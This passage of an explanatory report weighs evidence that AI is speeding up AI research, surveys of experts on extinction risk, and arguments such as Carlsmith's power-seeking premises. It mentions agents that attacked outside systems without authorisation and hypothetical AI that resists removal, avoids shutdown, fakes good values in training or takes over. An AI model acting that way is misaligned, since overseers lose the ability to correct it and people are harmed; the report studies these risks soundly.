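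If AI caused all of that 17%, Cotra's method implies that OpenAI's researchers became about 1.8 times as fast, assuming algorithms supplied half of the growth and before accounting for diminishing returns. A survey of 101 OpenAI employees fits this estimate fairly well. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents can produce as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's output by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, but respondents had to weigh AI against something they value, which the Slack polls did not require.

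OpenAI's agents still fail at much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

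Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. These changes could inflate the success rate as researchers learn which tasks suit the agents, or depress it as they come to trust the agents with harder ones.

People also still supply most of the ideas. The researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said that people came up with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. If that becomes common, AI will contribute to the part of research that has depended most on people.

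### Why the two companies might differ

Anthropic may have been catching up. Naam argues that much of its acceleration came from starting behind its rivals, and a company can usually adopt known ideas faster than the leader can discover new ones. METR compares Anthropic with its own past, while the figure for OpenAI compares OpenAI with leading models in general. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic was improving more slowly than its rivals then, it could have doubled its pace without now improving much faster than they do.

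Extra spending could be another cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Their result is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because money also pays for staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

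Faster growth in training compute now looks less likely to explain the apparent acceleration in AI progress. Before METR's assessment, Todd thought in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up, because Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it. METR has since examined several newer models and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Mowshowitz reports that Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's internal data, now expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

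The coming year should help show which explanation is better. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, it should slow to about the pace of other leading companies. If AI was the main cause, Anthropic should keep its faster pace, and OpenAI should speed up as its own agents improve.

Comparing companies would be easier if they published the same measurements. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that by early December OpenAI had released figures on the perplexity of its base models and proposed this as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks, but it covers only pretraining and misses what a model later learns from reinforcement learning, which has produced much recent progress.

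### Good test scores and messy research

Both companies' indices rely on tasks with clear right answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at everything else. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason. It also says the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

Naam makes the strongest case that the tests are misleading. He estimates that AI systems at Google reach 80% reliability only on research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes, and those at OpenAI only on tasks that take about 16 minutes. Estimates derived from the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

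Even a 100-fold gap would close in a little over two years if task length doubled every four months, because a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings. But if real research tasks keep lengthening as slowly as Naam found at OpenAI, the gap will grow instead.

Naam's figures are evidence against forecasts that AI will soon replace researchers, but weaker evidence against METR's finding that it helps them. An assistant that fails one time in five can still save a researcher a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot, but it can't make researchers ten times as fast if they have to check everything carefully.

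### Can the acceleration feed itself?

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process, which requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner. In July, METR published a discussion by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much harder each further improvement is. Suppose that every time AI's abilities double, research becomes 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 1.2/1.5, or 80%, of the time of the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.8 months and the third about 3.8. If research instead becomes only 1.2 times as fast and the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last,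 and progress slows down even though AI is still helping.

If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 30 months, because 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30. If each takes 90% as long, the limit is 60 months. A small error in the ratio can therefore change a forecast by years, which is why forecasts of this process disagree so much. Physical limits would stop real progress before it reached infinitely many doublings.

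METR found that progress changed once from one steady pace to another, twice as fast. This finding does not give us the ratio, and a single change of pace is not yet continuing acceleration. Cotra's headline forecast, that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, applies only if the acceleration compounds. She has a reason to expect some compounding, because with diminishing returns, AI's contribution must already be growing to keep progress at twice its old rate.

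Several things could weaken the feedback. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes two from OpenAI's September report. Tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time as AI does the rest, and computing power may become scarcer relative to the number of ideas researchers want to test. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and is not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's conclusion.

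Money also limits the use of AI agents. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. At that growth rate, the figure would reach about $43,000 a day six months later. OpenAI pays less than list price, and prices may fall, but usage can't grow that fast for long unless the agents produce something worth the cost. Any better algorithms they find may well be worth it, because those make every later model cheaper to train or run.

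People also decide how far to let the process go. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and it wants governments to require companies to report their progress towards it.

### Forecasts after METR's report

Others besides the AI Futures Project also moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed how slowly AI was becoming useful, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself would be surprised, though not shocked, if no AI were close to taking over AI research by the end of 2028, assuming developers did nothing to slow down. But he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

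These revisions add little to the evidence from the assessment, because the forecasters made them after reading the same redacted report. If METR has misjudged the cause of Anthropic's progress, many of them will be wrong together. The revisions are more useful for showing how much METR's findings matter to people who had already thought carefully about the subject.

### When faster progress means greater danger

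Faster research brings dangerous abilities sooner, but it makes them more dangerous only if safety work fails to keep up. Suppose a dangerous ability is four years away and the safeguards against it need four years of work. If AI doubles the speed of both the research leading to the ability and the safety work, the ability arrives in two years and the safeguards are ready. If AI doubles the speed of that research but makes safety work only 1.2 times as fast, developers will have done 2.4 years of the safety work when the ability arrives, or 60% of what they need.

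Safety work may gain less from AI. Current AI is most helpful on tasks with a clear test of success, and nobody has such a test for whether a model is hiding its aims. OpenAI's pretraining researchers said they got some ideas from Codex, but the company's safety monitoring researchers said all their main ideas for the two Astra models came from people. That is a small sample, and the monitoring researchers may have found fewer uses for Codex so far.

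Companies can compensate by putting more people on safety and alignment. OpenAI's recorded work in these areas grew by 77% between January and September, partly through hiring and partly because researchers moved from other projects.

Outside scrutiny is harder to speed up than AI development. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and if its main estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 22 weeks. At least one of the unreleased models finished training before METR finished the assessment.

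## Does it count as evidence that most experts say AI is dangerous?

Few people can judge the evidence about AI for themselves, because much of it is secret or highly technical. Most rely on what others think, as they do about medicines and bridges. It is sensible, for example, to take a drug because nearly all doctors recommend it. People who make the "everyone knows" argument reason the same way about AI, concluding that it is dangerous because most people or most experts supposedly think so.

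If "everyone" means the public, the argument is weak. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a poll a year later, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). But people answering a poll may not have thought hard about probabilities. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median answer was 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). YouGov and the Institute questioned different people, but it is hard to see how most of a population could think extinction likely and a disaster with 50 deaths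 unlikely.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among experts is good evidence when they reached their views independently, have been right about similar questions before, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Doctors who recommend an old drug meet the first two conditions fairly well, because many separate trials have tested the drug and patients' recovery shows whether the doctors were right.

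Independence matters more than the number of experts. Suppose each expert's estimate contains some error, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of n such estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 100/30.7, or about three independent experts. Asking more people barely helps, since even a million experts with the same correlation would count as only about 3.3 independent ones. If the correlation were 0.05, the original 100 would count as about 17.

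The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the correlation for beliefs about AI catastrophe. The correlation is probably not small, because AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same new models. The results of the 2022 tournament also suggest this. Independent errors would have mostly cancelled out in a large group, but the groups as a whole underestimated AI progress.

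No expert has a track record on whether AI is dangerous. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting to see if it was right. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimates of extinction risk, unlike most forecasts that reach policymakers, don't come from a validated model or method. They are right, but this is as much a reason to doubt low estimates as high ones.

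### The largest surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It published the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the events that alarmed people in 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The mean was 18.3%.

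*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 edition. The median therefore doubled to 10%, while the mean hardly changed. This doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them choose 10% or above.

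The wording of the questions also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Answers about timing vary even more. Two questions in the latest edition described nearly the same event, but the median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for machines that could take over every occupation.

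Another problem is that most researchers didn't answer. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused in an earlier year. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the results are too high. But AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less. Some of those researchers are very worried, so missing them could make the results too low. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

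An older survey shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 how likely it was that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. The average answer was 24% among people who had attended conferences on general AI, 18% among people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the most cited AI researchers, and 6% among members of a Greek professional association. The first two groups had attended events that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise, and were much more likely to reply than the other two.

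### Is it really "most"?

Whether most experts agree depends on the claim. These are results from the latest AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio gives them:

| View | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| More AI safety research is needed | 72% |
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar | 51% |
| At least a 25% chance of extinction or similar | 26% |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals deserves substantial or extreme concern | 46% |
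| AI that spreads false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 83% |
| Slower progress would make them most optimistic | 34% |
| Faster progress would make them most optimistic | 34% |

Most researchers do want more work on safety, and this is not new. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The 51% figure is much less certain. Its sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points, and answers from the nine in ten who did not reply could easily have moved it further above half or below it.

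Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of the researchers in the same survey put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". The researchers do disagree about how large the risk is, but roughly three quarters put it at 1% or more, and a 1% chance of losing everything would be intolerable in almost any other industry. The survey therefore shows broad support for the modest conclusion that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but no majority for the strong conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

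People also change the claim when they repeat it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher saw about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if development continues. The survey's question also covered humanity permanently losing power, which people could survive.

Researchers who give 10% may not think about the subject much. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk first when asked an open question about their concerns. The two surveys are compatible, just as a homeowner can worry mainly about the mortgage and still think a fire possible and insure against it.

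### Panels, letters and personal estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives lower figures than AI Impacts' researchers. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026), the panel thought AI had a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe before the end of 2030, and a 2% chance of causing one by mid-century. The institute defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This excludes a takeover that kills few people, which AI Impacts' question includes. AI Impacts' question also has no deadline.

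The same panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. They thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031, which implies a probability of about 16% by then.

The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were far more pessimistic. They rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025 and judged that 18 each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with 16%. Both groups were experts, so a claim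 about what experts say means little unless it specifies which experts.

Open letters are weaker evidence than surveys because nobody counts the people who read them and did not sign. In 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Daniela Amodei among them. The statement put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gave no probability, so people who thought the risk was 1% and people who thought it was 90% could both sign. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, is also a weak guide to what most researchers think. Letters do show that well-informed people are willing to state their worry publicly.

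In September 2026 some insiders estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of their estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. Spread evenly, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year and Williams's figure is about 33% a year. Williams's condition explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable figure. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

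### If the experts misjudged progress, why trust them on danger?

People who cite experts' mistakes about AI progress but still trust them on danger can argue that the mistakes ran in a known direction. Researchers expected too little progress, and a consistent error can be corrected, so on this argument their estimates of danger should be adjusted upwards.

The reply works only if the forecasters' error is steady, like the clock's, and for AI it has not been entirely steady. In 2022 the superforecasters expected less progress than the domain experts. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Forecasters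 can learn from their mistakes, so a correction based on their errors in 2022 might now be too large. They have also sometimes overestimated harm, as when they expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did.

The reply also depends on people expecting more danger when they expect faster progress. They do, but the size of the effect varies. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Astral Codex Ten quotes the organisers' finding that this rose to 1% when they asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. That effect is larger, but the rapid scenario involved much more capable AI as well as an earlier arrival.

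Between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers brought their forecasts forward by 14 years without becoming noticeably more worried. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 to 2047. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median in 2023 was also 5%, on a slightly different question.

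So correcting for the experts' underestimation of the speed of AI progress raises their estimates of danger, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but the corrected estimates are still 10% or less.

Some researchers worried about AI long before its progress became surprisingly fast. In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to his report, quoted by Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Researchers are still divided after fifty years of progress, which suggests that much of their disagreement is about something other than how fast AI advances.

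### Are the better forecasters more worried?

Forecasters have no track record on extinction, but we can check whether those who forecast well on other questions share a view of it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the 2022 tournament. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had answers, then compared the groups' median estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

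Neither side can claim the better forecasters, but this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill is unrelated to beliefs about AI risk. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and the tournament's main groups differed too little in skill to reveal much of a link. Domain experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI, and they gave it a higher chance of causing extinction, about 3%. That counts slightly in favour of the more worried group, though this evidence may rest on a single shared misjudgement about language models. The experts also varied in what they were expert in. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only some of the participants.

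The institute expects to learn more in 2030, when the next large set of questions will have answers.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics who were not, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, also paid for the project. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

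Both groups' estimates hardly changed. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to the risk from politicians and the public. Both groups had listened to each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

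The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the typical pair's disagreement by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be a poor crux, as did AI's near-term effect on the economy. This matters for the argument from surprise because both groups already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. News that such AI was coming could not resolve much of their disagreement. The sceptics said that demonstrations of harmful behaviour would make them more worried, while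 the worried participants cared most about whether alignment research succeeded. By the sceptics' own standard, the attack on Hugging Face should have made them somewhat more worried, but nobody seems to have asked them whether it did.

Their disagreement came from different views of how the world usually works. The sceptics started from the assumption that it changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as widespread misery, the median estimates of the risk were 40% for the worried group and 30% for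 the sceptics.

Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of view would signal new evidence, which is reasonable. But this influence also means that opinions within each group are not independent, so agreement among many people may be only slightly stronger evidence than agreement among a few.

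The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show what experts in general believe. It does show that intelligent people can study the same arguments for weeks and still give risk estimates that differ more than a hundredfold, so an outsider who defers to experts still has to choose which ones.

### The warnings of November 2026

The most alarming recent testimony comes from three people discussed earlier. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in a runaway loop, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. Cotra's simple extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year, and she expected that systems produced by an intelligence explosion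 could easily defeat humanity in a conflict.

All three know the subject well, and they have not always made the same mistakes. Kokotajlo's scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, while Christiano underestimated how fast progress would be. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who used to expect different things than when it comes from people who agreed all along.

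But they are far from independent. Christiano and Cotra are married, all three belong to a small community that has worried about AI for years, and much of their new evidence comes from METR's report on Anthropic. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, their three opinions would count as much as 1.25 independent ones. Christiano was alarmed before that report, which is one sign of independence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) recorded that in September he already saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

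These experts have mixed interests. Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. That is a weak explanation of Christiano's warning, since he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and slowing development would cost OpenAI a great deal of money. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. It also disclosed that one co-author of the Anthropic report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. People who work on AI risk have a professional stake in the risk being real, just as epidemiologists have a stake in the danger of epidemics. In both cases, the sensible response is to check their evidence.

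Well-informed people disagree with them. Mother Jones reports that even within this community, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Critics outside it doubt that the recent growth in money and computing power will continue, or that better AI researchers would be enough to produce a runaway process. LeCun thinks the biggest danger is that a few companies will control AI, and through it what people read and believe. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, 20 of whom counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see more unreleased evidence, but they also work among people who expect rapid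 progress.

The three warnings are a good reason to examine the evidence closely, but not to adopt any particular probability. Christiano gave no number for his "reasonable chance", so if the six months pass without incident, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was. Cotra herself said that the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

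## Which arguments that AI is more dangerous than other technologies hold up?

People who don't know which AI experts to trust can still examine the reasons experts give. In 2024, AI Impacts collected ten of the main arguments that AI is dangerous, with premises and counterarguments for each. Several describe the same path to catastrophe in different terms, so someone persuaded by all ten has fewer than ten independent reasons to worry.

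We can ask three questions about each argument. Do its premises imply that AI poses an existential risk? Does it depend on something that other powerful technologies lack? Does fast progress make its premises more likely to be true? An argument that fails only on the second question is still a reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't show that AI is uniquely dangerous.

| Argument | Does the conclusion follow? | Does it single out AI? | Does fast progress support it? | What it supports |
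|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agents will have the wrong goals | Only if the goals are bad enough and the agents can overpower people | Yes | Partly: it bears on ability more than on goals | Special danger |
| AI will dominate people as people dominate animals | Weakly, by analogy | Yes | Partly | Special danger, weakly |
| People will hand their decisions to AI | Only if they can't take them back | Partly | Yes | Danger |
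| Events will move too fast for people to steer | Only if people can't keep up or slow events down | Yes, if AI keeps speeding up its own development | Yes, directly | Special danger, on that condition |
| AI will help some people impose a future that others would hate | Possibly | No | A little | Danger |
| AI will help people build other catastrophic technologies | Only if the technologies are feasible and somebody uses them | Barely | Yes, where AI gains the relevant abilities | Danger |
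| Nobody understands how powerful AI systems work | It follows that accidents are likely, but not that they will be catastrophic | Partly | Yes, when developers fail to predict abilities | Danger |
| AI will intensify harmful competition | Possibly | No | A little | Danger |
| AI will have very large effects | No | No | Yes, but this adds little | Neither |
| Experts think the risk is substantial | As far as the experts are reliable | No | No | Danger, weakly |

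### Capable agents with the wrong goals

Suppose developers build AI agents that pursue goals with little supervision, and make them extremely capable because capable agents are useful. If no one works out how to give these agents goals compatible with human welfare, they could gain enough power to pursue their goals at our expense.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains that an AI agent whose goals conflicted with ours might try to spread and to stop people from removing it, and that it might plan better than they do. An ordinary accident can also be hard to clean up, as with radioactive contamination, but the contamination isn't trying to spread or to prevent its removal.

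The agent could become a rival without hating anyone. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could both be happy with red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals.

However, Grace doubts that useful AI systems would pursue their goals so relentlessly. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed responses, such as raising its hands when it enters the kitchen. The robot could keep a house tidy without looking for a cleverer way to do it. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, so customers may prefer predictable AI systems too.

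This objection has weakened since 2022. Companies now sell agents that plan their own work, and some agents have attacked outside systems to achieve their goals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that nobody had specifically authorised those actions.

Grace's point about short-term goals has held up better. Someone who cares only about winning their current chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources. An agent that wants a high test score may have a reason to break into one company, but not to take over the world. Even an agent with long-term goals might not find a takeover worth the effort. Grace gives the example of wanting romance in her own life. She grants that controlling the universe would help if it took no effort, but it would take far too much to be a sensible way to pursue that goal.

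Grace also doubts that an agent's goals must match ours exactly. People's values differ, and most of us can tolerate that. Yudkowsky argued that leaving a single value out of a machine's goals, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares such an omission to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but an image generator that has learned from many photographs almost never does. An AI system that learns our values from many examples might likewise get them nearly right.

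One of Grace's readers replied that checking whether a machine has understood a value is much harder than checking whether a picture has a nose. Grace accepts that her comparison fails if a system learns to fake good values during training, because its real goals could then be almost anything.

Finally, she questions whether intelligence brings power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the twentieth century, worked with about 100,000 others to build the atomic bomb, and it still took years. So an AI system slightly smarter than any human shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society.

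This is a good objection to stories in which one clever machine quickly takes over. It is less reassuring about thousands of copies of a model that have read much of what humanity has written and can work together. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating. But they might lack legal rights, money and trust, and the payment for their work would go to their owners. These are real obstacles for an agent that obeys the law, though one that can break into bank accounts could get around some of them.

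### Would the same argument condemn companies?

Grace's best objection is that the argument seems to apply to companies too. They pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare, they can do things that no individual can, and they seek power. If the argument were sound as it stands, companies should already have ruined the world.

Some people in the AI Impacts discussion thought companies could be an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. One reader pointed to companies that ignored signs that leaded petrol was harmful and so exposed about half of today's American adults to lead as children. But governments eventually restricted leaded petrol, and most people think the harm that companies do is manageable.

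Grace says that anyone who accepts the argument about AI but not the one about companies must add whatever distinguishes the two cases to the argument's premises. The most important difference is probably that companies consist of people. An employee can refuse an order, resign or call the police, and even a ruthless director needs breathable air. A company run entirely by AI agents would lack these limits unless somebody built them in. The same reader noted that multinational companies already hire teams of accountants to find gaps in tax law, and that an organisation with plenty of AI could search for gaps in every rule meant to restrain it.

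With this addition, the argument supports the claim that AI is more dangerous than other technologies. It doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, because agents may have tolerable goals, or people may stop them. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned a version of this argument into a calculation. He considered AI agents that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He then estimated the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

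| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some agents in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
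| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives the overall risk:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Fast progress is most directly relevant to the first premise, but even if that premise were certain, the result would rise only to about 8%. The other premises matter at least as much, and some evidence since 2021 is relevant to them.

The second premise now looks close to certain. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of specialised systems might do most tasks without planning agents, but companies are competing to sell agents. If the first two premises are both certain, the risk is about 10%.

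The third premise is harder to judge. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to raise its probability, since developers evidently found it hard to train agents that stay within their limits, but developers have also corrected some bad behaviour, which is a reason to lower it. If the first two premises are certain, raising the third from 40% to 60% gives a risk of about 15%, and lowering it to 20% gives about 5%. So someone could accept that powerful agents are coming and still arrive at Carlsmith's original figure if they had also become more hopeful about controlling them.

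Incidents can also make the fourth premise less likely if developers and governments respond well, or more likely if they see clear warnings and carry on regardless. Carlsmith expected smaller failures before any trillion-dollar disaster, and thought these might frighten people into preventing it.

The fifth premise depends partly on speed, because rapid improvement would leave people less time to contain agents that had begun to seize power. Raising it to 60%, the same as the third, and treating the first two as certain gives a risk of about 22%. These figures are illustrations, but they show that moderate changes to several premises affect the estimate more than certainty about one.

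In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Certainty about the first premise would have raised it only to 8%, so he must have changed his mind about something other than when powerful AI would arrive.

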